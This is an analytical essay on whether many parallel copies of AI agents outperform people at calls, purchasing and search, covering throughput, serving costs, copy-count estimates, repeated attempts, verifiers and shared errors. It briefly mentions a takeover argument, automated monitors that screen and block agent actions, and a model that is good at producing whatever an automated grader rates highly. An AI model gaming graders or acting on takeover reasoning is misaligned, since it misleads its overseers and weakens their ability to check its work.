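# Parallel calls, orders and searches as a superhuman advantage of AI agents

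## The argument and the terms it uses

A person who wants price quotes from a thousand suppliers has to ring them one after another. At five minutes a call, that takes about 83 hours, or two full working weeks. An AI agent (a program built on an AI model that takes actions such as calls, purchases, searches or code edits towards a goal over many steps) can make the thousand calls at the same time by running many copies, where a copy is one running instance of the model or agent. Each call still lasts five minutes, because the supplier talks at the ordinary speed, but the agent finishes the list in little more than the time of its longest call. The copies can do this even if each one is less clever than the person. The calls to pubs about their prices, described under "Phone calls and messages", are a real example.

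A larger argument about AI capability starts from this contrast. It has no canonical statement. People make it in pieces, of which Holden Karnofsky's count of how many copies of a model could run at once is one. Put in order, the pieces give four premises:

1. Agents already exceed people in the throughput of communication, purchasing and information retrieval. The measurements are in "Phone calls and messages", "Orders and payments" and "Searching and reading"; "How thousands of copies run at once, and what they cost" deals with whether anyone can afford the copies.
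2. Much real-world power comes from these activities. Companies and governments act on the world largely by talking to people, buying things and finding things out. The same three activity sections give the evidence on what such work achieves, and the argument that AI systems could take over, which leans on this premise, comes under "Whether throughput and engineering skill together make a step change".
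3. Engineering skill is the missing part. An agent that can ring every supplier of pumps still needs to know what to build with a pump. "Engineering work done by many agents" tests this.
4. Once engineering skill arrives, capability jumps. The usual name for such a jump is a step change: a gain that is large compared with the improvement that caused it. "What many attempts can buy" supplies the theory, and the section on the step change tests the claim itself.

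The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. Engineering skill could be one of several missing parts, in which case another part would become the bottleneck once that skill was supplied. The argument also depends partly on the word "arrives". A skill that improves a little every month doesn't arrive on a particular date, so any jump would have to come from the way the parts fit together.

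### Throughput, latency and reasoning quality

Throughput is the number of tasks that all the copies together finish per unit of time. Latency is the time one task takes from start to finish. Reasoning quality is how good and reliable one copy's judgement is on one task. If N copies each take time L per task, throughput is N/L, so extra copies raise throughput but do not change latency. If each call takes five minutes, a thousand copies make 12,000 calls an hour while the person makes twelve, and the latency is five minutes in both cases.

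Poorer reasoning reduces the share of calls that produce a usable result. Suppose the person gets a usable quote from 95% of calls and a copy from only 60%. At full capacity, the copies then get 7,200 usable quotes an hour and the person about eleven. The copies also get 4,800 bad ones. How much harm these do depends on whether anyone can tell them from the good ones and on the consequences of each error. A garbled price requires another call, while a mistaken order for forty tonnes of steel leaves the buyer with the steel.

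Extra copies don't speed up a task whose steps depend on one another. A ten-round negotiation that takes one copy fifty minutes would also take a thousand copies fifty minutes, because every offer depends on the last reply. Racing is a partial way round this, since it uses extra throughput to reduce latency, though inefficiently. *AI & Humans* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that assigned up to five teams of agents to the same task, each on its own path, and waited for the first to finish. Five teams typically returned a result about twice as fast as one, for about twice the total computing bill.

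### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. The usual analogy is the difference between people and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* adds that the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Roughly, the speed form improves latency, the collective form improves throughput, and the quality form improves reasoning quality.

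A thousand copies of an agent making phone calls at once most resemble the collective form of superintelligence. In that form, an extra member helps only if it has work it can do without waiting for the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, unless they found some clever way to complement each other. If the task were to find ten unrelated facts, the ten people would be as quick as the fast one.

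Splitting the work also requires the parts to communicate, so the post concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do at least as well as a collective at any task. It allows one exception, that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single model probably benefit less from this diversity than people do, because the copies all had the same training.

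Even when work can be split, adding workers may not produce proportionally more results. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, a reader called PhilGoetz claimed, from his own count of major advances, that significant discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. By that count, the total rate of significant discoveries stayed about the same. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that a field can absorb only so much of what its members produce. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, answered that the simple experiments get used up and each new one is much harder than the last. PhilGoetz had not published the count, and both explanations fit it. Thousands of AI copies could help a field absorb more results by reading them, but they could do much less about a shortage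 of easy problems.

Bostrom sets the bar for collective superintelligence so high that, he writes, any existing collective would need a very great degree of enhancement to reach it. He ties the threshold to the performance of the early twenty-first century. Humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors since prehistory, so today's society would come close to qualifying against a Pleistocene baseline. With a lower bar, every large company would be a superintelligence and the word would pick out nothing new. However, Bostrom's threshold moves with the date, which is odd if something special is supposed to happen when a system crosses it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accordingly calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

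The corporate comparison matters for the first premise because a company can also make a thousand calls at once, by employing a thousand callers. Beating one person at throughput is therefore a weak test, and an agent's advantage over an organisation has to come from cost, from how quickly it can add and dismiss workers, or from coordination. Coordination is the least certain of these. Agents can share files and instructions almost instantly, but somebody or something still has to divide the work sensibly.

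### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

In *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier offer an alternative framework. They argue that people will often use AI for jobs it does less well than a person, wherever it has an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Speed matters for tasks such as sharpening video images, which people can do, but far too slowly. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does well in one place at a time. Their example is advertising, where models set bids for space on web pages thousands of times per second. Scope is the range of tasks one system can handle, even if specialists beat it at each. Sophistication is the number of interacting factors a system can take into account, as in predicting how a protein folds. They write that it is enough for AI to be "adequate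 and scalable", so its accuracy must be tolerable but need not be superhuman.

The two schemes overlap less than they seem to. Scale is close to Bostrom's collective form, but the programs that bid for advertising space don't need to work together, and scale is measured against a human worker's reach, not everything humanity can do. Scope has no counterpart among Bostrom's three forms. Bostrom asks what kind of mind would surpass ours in general, while Sanders and Schneier ask what limits a particular task. A thousand simultaneous calls already count as a superhuman advantage by Sanders and Schneier's test if the number of calls was the obstacle, though they fall far short of superintelligence by Bostrom's. Sanders and Schneier's test is more useful for phone calls and orders, since collecting a thousand quotes doesn't require general superintelligence. The fourth premise is a stronger claim,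 and a long list of tasks that copies do adequately will not establish it.

Sanders and Schneier's scheme also limits the first premise. With a fixed amount of computing power, one generally has to choose between running many copies of a simple model and running a few copies of a sophisticated one. Greater scale also helps little where a lack of scale wasn't the problem. Companies install customer-service chatbots because they scale, but the bots often keep customers from getting help. Their later essay applies this point to agents. It cites the experience of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that teams of agents are poorly suited to work in which all the agents must share the same context or many steps depend on each other. Anthropic chose research for such a team because it can be divided into isolated searches.

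The fourth premise requires that a difference of degree can become a difference of kind. *Where AI Provides Value* gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers that trade faster than people ended up doing a different sort of trading, with its own strategies and risks. This is a fair example of a change in quantity alone producing a change in kind. But it concerns speed in a market where everything is already electronic, so it is a weak guide to agents whose calls and deliveries run at human pace.

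### What "without human-level reasoning" means in late 2026

In early 2025 the phrase still described AI models fairly well. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) argued that models were not obviously better than people at judgement but made up for it with speed and scale, and it compared them to chess computers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on 480 custom chess chips, so Kasparov was arguably playing a large team. Deep Blue won narrowly, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Conventional engines were beating the best players well before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, although the essay says computers pulled far ahead only when such engines added neural networks, which gave them something like judgement. Search at scale, with rather crude judgement, therefore went further in chess than the essay allows. But chess, unlike most telephone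 calls, has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

The same essay noted that the best models could solve about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests on which a typical adult would probably solve none. Models have improved a great deal since then. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that his company's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown has a commercial interest in the claim, but to find models reasoning worse than people, one now has to look at long tasks and judgement rather than exam questions.

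The standard measure for long tasks is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary current to October 2026, gives leading models horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% success but only 3 to 4 hours at 80%, and the gap is not closing because the two trends rise together. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs to be illegitimate. The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) stated in January that it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

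METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published its new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

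Models' judgement lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, but either way models have improved.

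AI models have much shorter time horizons on everyday work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times longer.

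The nine-minute figure weakens the third premise far more than the first, because no engineering project is that short. A five-minute call fits within nine minutes, provided telephone work is no harder per minute than research, and a thousand such calls are a thousand short tasks rather than one long one.

That leaves two cases of high throughput without human-level reasoning. One is the small model, which is weaker than a skilled person at nearly everything but cheap enough to run in great numbers. In Anthropic's research product, as Sanders and Schneier describe it, the strongest model leads and divides up the work, and a cheaper, faster model fills the more numerous subordinate roles. The argument for using the small model depends on its low price and on each piece of work being simple enough for it to handle.

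The other case is a strong model with uneven judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, gives GPT-6.2 Astra "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). By his account, it solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an automated grader will rate highly, but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. He finds the model highly useful when the user can arrange the work so that it needs no wisdom. This matters more when running many copies, because a thousand copies of one model can misread an instruction in the same way and place a thousand wrong orders before anyone checks.

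## How thousands of copies run at once, and what they cost

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training, stay the same whoever is using it. One set of weights, loaded onto a chip or spread over a group of chips, can therefore serve many conversations at once, so a thousand copies of a model do not need a thousand computers. The copies differ only in the text each has processed so far.

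### One set of weights, many conversations

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To serve many users, the computer repeats a short cycle:

1. It processes each new prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in the chip's memory. This store is the conversation's key-value cache, and it saves the chip from reprocessing the whole text for each new word.
2. It groups the conversations in progress into a batch.
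3. It moves the weights from memory to the chip's arithmetic units and applies them to every conversation in the batch. Each conversation gains one token.
4. It removes the conversations that have finished, admits waiting ones and goes back to step 3.

Early systems waited for a whole batch to finish before admitting new requests, so a slot freed by a short answer stayed empty until the longest answer was done. *LLMRunner* (2026) credits a system called Orca with the token-by-token admission in step 4, known as continuous batching.

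Batching pays because moving the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic for one conversation. In a lecture on Dwarkesh Podcast, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), the engineer Reiner Pope takes the time for one step as the larger of two quantities:

- compute time = B × N_active / F
- memory time = (N_total + B × L × k) / W

Here B is the number of conversations in the batch, N_active the number of weights used per token, N_total the total number of weights, F the chip's arithmetic speed, L the length of each conversation, k the cache needed per token and W the speed at which the chip reads its memory. For simplicity, the formulas count one byte and one operation per weight. N_total is not multiplied by B because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch.

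Suppose a hypothetical model with 100 GB of weights runs on one chip that has 192 GB of memory and reads 5,000 GB a second, the top values that *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) lists for current chips. *Vesta* (2026) reports that a 64,000-token conversation takes up 10 GB of cache on a model called Hy3, and this example assumes the same. With one such conversation, the chip reads 110 GB per token and produces 45 tokens a second. With nine, the memory is full and each conversation slows to 26 tokens a second, but the chip's total rises to 237. If the conversations are only 2,000 tokens long, as in a brief phone call, 288 fit and the total is about 7,600 tokens a second, provided the arithmetic units keep up. Each caller still gets 26 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk.

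No comparable method exists for reducing latency. Spreading the weights over more chips reduces the time needed to read them, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one such exchange on a common Nvidia server, even if the chips exchange only a single byte. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend 6 milliseconds per token on these exchanges. That limits it to about 170 tokens a second, however many chips it uses, unless it can produce several tokens in one step.

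### What runs out first

With long conversations, memory runs out first. As *Mind the Delay* (2026) explains, early systems made this worse by reserving enough cache for each conversation to reach the maximum length, which few do. Newer systems allocate memory in small blocks as the text grows. This fits more conversations on a chip, but a request that fits when the server accepts it can overflow the memory later as it grows. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) analyses this new risk.

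Agents are harder to serve than chat users. An agent calls the model, waits for a tool such as a web search, and then calls the model again with everything it has gathered. If the server has deleted the cache in the meantime, it has to process the whole history again. *CONCUR* (2026) measured how often the needed cache was still there when many agents shared the model DeepSeek-V3. Under heavy load the rate fell to 32%, even with a cap on the number of requests in progress. Moving caches to the computer's ordinary memory kept the rate high, but the transfers took so long that the agents gained little. Beyond some point, adding agents to a fixed set of chips makes all of them slower, so *CONCUR* limits the number of agents to let each admitted agent keep its cache.

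Compute runs out first when there are many short conversations. Once the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, each additional conversation lengthens the step proportionally, so total throughput stops rising.

More chips relieve both shortages, if they are available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic has signed long-term commitments worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

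Copies also face limits other than chips. AI companies cap the number of requests an account can send per minute, and a thousand copies may share one login, one telephone provider or one bank account. They also share a supervisor. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* called running swarms of agents "expensive and exhausting" and reported that developers were complaining of burnout from managing them.

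### How many copies a training cluster could run

Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one owns enough chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put numbers on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, and took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing such a system would need. Training takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Then:

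10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

Karnofsky therefore estimates "several hundred million copies for about a year each", which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. A cluster that trained the model in a year could run about 300 million copies, and one that trained it in four months could run nearly a billion. The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that input to her central value would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. He adds that using all her central assumptions together would give a higher total, because they also raise the computing needed for training.

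Tom Davidson, who had written a report on how fast AI might overtake people, made a similar calculation for an existing model in 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He took an outside estimate that training GPT-4 used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed the training lasted four months, which means the training cluster delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Generating one token with a model of that size takes about 10^12 FLOP, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

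A larger model takes more computing both to train and to run, so model size cancels out of this ratio, leaving the amount of training data. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as running does, so the computing that trained a model on D tokens can later produce roughly 3D tokens. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the data, so his count of parallel tasks grows tenfold each time, to millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6.

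Davidson notes that the cluster could not hold 300,000 sets of weights and does not need to, because one set serves many tasks, but he leaves out the caches. If every task had a 64,000-token history and its cache took as much memory as Hy3's, the caches would fill 3 million GB, which is all the memory of about 15,600 chips of the largest kind. The computation would need only about 3,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. So his estimate is reasonable for short tasks but probably several times too high for agents with long histories.

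In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" partly as AI whose training resources could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the number of copies matches the clusters projected for about 2027 but shows no calculation. Two million copies at fifty times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million at human speed, which is not far from Karnofsky's figure. Davidson also allows for fewer, faster copies, with 100,000 at a hundred times human speed in place of 10 million at human speed.

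Copies can't easily reach the high end of that range when they write. If human speed is ten tokens a second, as Davidson assumes, a hundredfold speed-up means 1,000 tokens a second, far more than the cap of 170 in the example above. Reading is easier to speed up, because the chip can process all the tokens of a document together. Amodei himself says that the response time of software and the physical world may slow the copies down.

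### What Anthropic runs

The best public count of agents at work is much smaller than any of these estimates. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The count covers only that platform and excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers. Anthropic has very good access to chips, and it may have been able to run many more agents than it chose to use for its own research.

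Anthropic's monitors also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That is not a superhuman pace, although one decision may involve a lot of thinking or waiting a long time for a program to finish. People could not have checked a billion decisions, so software screened each one before the agent carried it out and blocked one in 47,000. Another automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them.

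The agents on the platform outnumbered the staff by at most about six to one. Mint reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which together imply at least 5,000 employees. The number of agents doesn't measure how much they achieved. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

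### A thousand agents for an hour

An agent's cost depends mainly on how much text it processes. Suppose an agent takes 45 steps an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, and at each step reads a history of 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000. It then processes about 2.3 million tokens an hour. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) assumes that Anthropic's models cost $1.75 per million tokens, averaged across reading and writing. At that price, one agent costs about $4 an hour and a thousand cost about $4,000.

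Harder work costs more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a safety-research project that Claude agents carried out, and gentic.news reports that it cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost $22,500 an hour.

The table compares both rates with a person who costs an assumed $30 an hour. The last column uses the earlier invented example of price quotes, in which the person and the agent each make twelve calls an hour. The person gets usable answers from 95% of calls and the agent from 60%.

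| Worker | Cost per hour | 1,000 hours | Cost per usable quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at the average token price | $4 | $4,000 | $0.56 |
| Agent at the research project's rate | $22.50 | $22,500 | $3.13 |
| Person at $30 an hour | $30 | $30,000 | $2.63 |

At $4 an hour, the agent is much cheaper than the person, even counting its failures. At $22.50, it costs less per hour but more per usable quote. A five-minute call involves little text, so it should cost closer to $4 an hour, but the table leaves out the cost of phone service, converting speech to text, and finding the 4,800 bad quotes.

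The price per hour also leaves out the agents' main advantage, which is speed. A thousand agents for one hour cost the same as one agent for a thousand hours, so the buyer pays nothing extra to have the work done today. One person working forty hours a week would need 25 weeks. A company could in principle hire a thousand people for an hour each, but finding and briefing them would cost far more than their wages.

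### The cost of reasoning

Karnofsky and Davidson made their estimates before there were reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer. A model that writes a hundred times as much text per task finishes a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. The chips can still run nearly as many copies at once, with a small loss because longer caches take more memory, but each copy finishes fewer tasks. Critics of the large estimates point to OpenAI's o3, which cost around $3,000 per task at its highest setting in late 2024. If the first human-level systems are that expensive, nobody will run hundreds of millions of them.

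Prices in 2026 support part of this objection. At $22.50 an hour, running 300 million agents for a year would cost about $59 trillion, half of the $118 trillion that Mint gives for the world's annual output. No company could afford that now. This does not refute Karnofsky, because customers pay more than it costs to run the chips, and he had the hardware of the 2030s in mind.

The objection does not rule out smaller numbers of agents. Anthropic's agents could have done about 130 hours of research for $3,000, though the comparison with o3 is loose because its tasks were of a different kind. 22V Research estimates that Anthropic could earn $45 billion a year by selling half of its computing output in 2026. If customers spent all of that on agents, they could run about 230,000 day and night at the research project's rate, or 1.3 million at $4 an hour. Amodei's "millions" of copies are therefore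 within reach, though they would not run at 10 to 100 times human speed. A buyer can already afford a thousand agents for an hour at either price.

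## What many attempts can buy

A buyer with a thousand agents for an hour can give each one its own task, so that the results add up, or have them all attempt the same task and discard most of the work. Extra attempts at the same task help only when one succeeds where the others fail, or does better than the others, and somebody can tell which one it is.

### Adding up, succeeding once and keeping the best

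When N copies each work on a separate task and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is N × p. Expected output therefore grows in proportion to N until the tasks run out, and copies that succeed less often than a person can match the person's output with modestly more attempts. In the earlier price-quote example, a person succeeds on 95% of calls and a copy on 60%, so the copies need about 1,583 calls to collect as many usable quotes as the person gets from 1,000.

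Other tasks need only one success, such as finding a proof or a supplier who has a rare part in stock. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is the coverage:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, ten attempts give about 10% coverage, and 100 attempts give 63%. The second hundred attempts add 23 percentage points, and the third hundred add less than nine. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

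Sometimes every attempt produces something usable and only the best one counts, as with the fastest program or the stiffest bridge design. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then

expected best = μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, derive it from the chance that all N draws fall below some level z, which is the chance for one draw multiplied by itself N times. It comes to about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

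This lets us calculate how much it costs to make up a gap in quality. The table compares a worker who can make many attempts with a rival who makes only one. The worker's average quality is lower than the rival's, but both have the same σ. Each of the worker's attempts costs $4, which pays for about an hour of an agent's time at the average token price.

| Gap in averages | Attempts needed to match the rival | Cost |
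|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 4 | $16 |
| 2σ | about 30 | $120 |
| 3σ | about 450 | $1,800 |
| 4σ | about 20,000 | $80,000 |

An agent can easily make thirty attempts, which most people can't, so it can readily close a gap of two standard deviations. A gap of four takes too many attempts for most purposes. The table also assumes that the rival tries only once. If the rival also makes thirty attempts and keeps the best, it is two standard deviations ahead again. Making many attempts therefore helps a weak model overtake a person much more easily than it helps it overtake a stronger model, because a person can't be copied and the stronger model's owner can copy it just as freely.

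How an AI system compares with people can depend on whether we count its average result or its best ones. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) tested AI models on past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, where programs compete for the best score on problems such as delivery routing. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044 points, against 1,260 for the human contestants. On AtCoder's rating, which a few exceptional results can raise a lot, o3 had 1,456 and the average person 1,414. *ALE-Bench* recommends the plain average for AI systems. That is the right measure of reliability, but the best results matter more to someone who can discard the failures.

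### Ten thousand tries at one problem

Modern work on coverage starts with *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models with up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. Coverage kept rising over the whole range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt per bug.

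Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $10.80 against $51 for the whole set, and fixed more bugs, 29.6% against 26.7%.

But coverage grew much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of contest problems per attempt. If every problem had that same chance, 10,000 attempts would solve about 86% of them, but Gemma solved 7.1%. The formula holds for each problem separately, and Gemma had a fair chance per attempt on a few problems and practically none on most. An older family of models, Pythia, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what repetition will achieve, which depends on whether the failures come from bad luck or from something the model cannot do.

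Brown and colleagues could count a bug as fixed because the software's own tests checked every attempt. On mathematics problems without such a check, the gains mostly disappeared. With Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But choosing the most common answer, or the one a separate scoring model rated highest, gave the correct answer about 41% of the time, and the extra 9,900 attempts improved this by less than one percentage point. Voting misses a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts because common mistakes appear more often.

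### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

The test, proof checker or person that separates good attempts from bad ones is called a verifier. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, it passes the right one and about ten wrong ones, so only 9% of what passes is right. Making a million attempts yields about 1,000 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones that pass, and the share is still 9%. In general,

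share of passed answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

where f is the fraction of wrong answers that pass. N does not appear in the formula. What matters is how f compares with p, and a verifier that is useless for rare successes can be excellent for common ones. If 60% of attempts are right, as with the copies collecting price quotes, the same verifier leaves more than 99% of the passed answers right. To reach 90% when one attempt in 1,000 is right, it may pass only about one wrong answer in 9,000.

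Rejecting right answers does less harm. A verifier that rejects half of them merely doubles the number of attempts needed.

This is the basis of the main reply to Brown and colleagues, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The researchers had models write short programs, at least 200 times per task on one of their two test sets, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed the usual ones. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the usual tests because they contained only whole numbers.

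The weaker models wrote more of these false successes, which limits how much extra attempts can help them. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a false success does damage. If a false success does four times as much harm as a true success does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing was free. This is because easy tasks get solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a pass is more often false. If the damage is large enough, the best number is zero. False successes increased much more slowly for some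 model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

The models in both studies are now old and the programs were short, so the figure of five attempts can't be assumed to apply to the agents of 2026. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that passes some wrong answers. It disappears when f is practically zero, as with a proof checker. Better models raise the ceiling by raising p and better tests raise it by lowering f, but running more copies changes neither p nor f.

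### Mistakes that copies share

The formulas for coverage and for the best result assume that attempts on the same task vary independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, however, and tend to go wrong in the same places. A standard measure of the damage is the effective number of independent answers,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two copies, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and stops there. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two.

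Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured ρ on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and averaged each team's answers on a logarithmic scale. Teams of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been centred on the true value, they would have cancelled and the reduction would have been 74–79%. The median correlation was 0.906, so by the formula thirty copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and so are a thousand copies.

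The copies' answers to a given question varied independently, but around the wrong value, and averaging removes only the variation. When the copies debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93% while their shared error stayed the same, so the agreement made the answers look more accurate than they were. These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off, so the correlation could be lower for better models.

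Measurements on newer models suggest that using several different models does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Much weaker open models made different mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six strong judges doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges. Yet the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strong models alone.

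Earlier, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that accurate models make more similar errors, but found almost the same correlation between strong models from different developers as between strong models from the same developer.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while the majority was right on 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. People share errors too, though apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the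 forecasting errors of three older models, against 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. A company with a thousand employees may therefore have an advantage in this respect over a thousand copies of one model.

Shared errors also weaken verifiers. A second check that passes 1% of wrong answers, independently of the first, would raise the share of right answers in the earlier example from 9% to 91%, but one that passes the same wrong answers as the first would leave it at 9%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared as many errors as one from the same family. The useful checkers were those that made different mistakes, which a user can discover only by testing them on questions with known answers.

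When each copy has its own task, correlation between their errors changes the risk of a large loss but not the average number of errors. Suppose a thousand purchasing agents each place one order, and each has a 1% chance of misreading its instructions. If they err independently, about ten orders go wrong. If they all err together, there is a 99% chance that every order is right and a 1% chance that all thousand are wrong. The average is ten wrong orders in both cases, but a firm might not survive a thousand wrong orders even if it can absorb ten.

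### Teams of ten against a hundred lone agents

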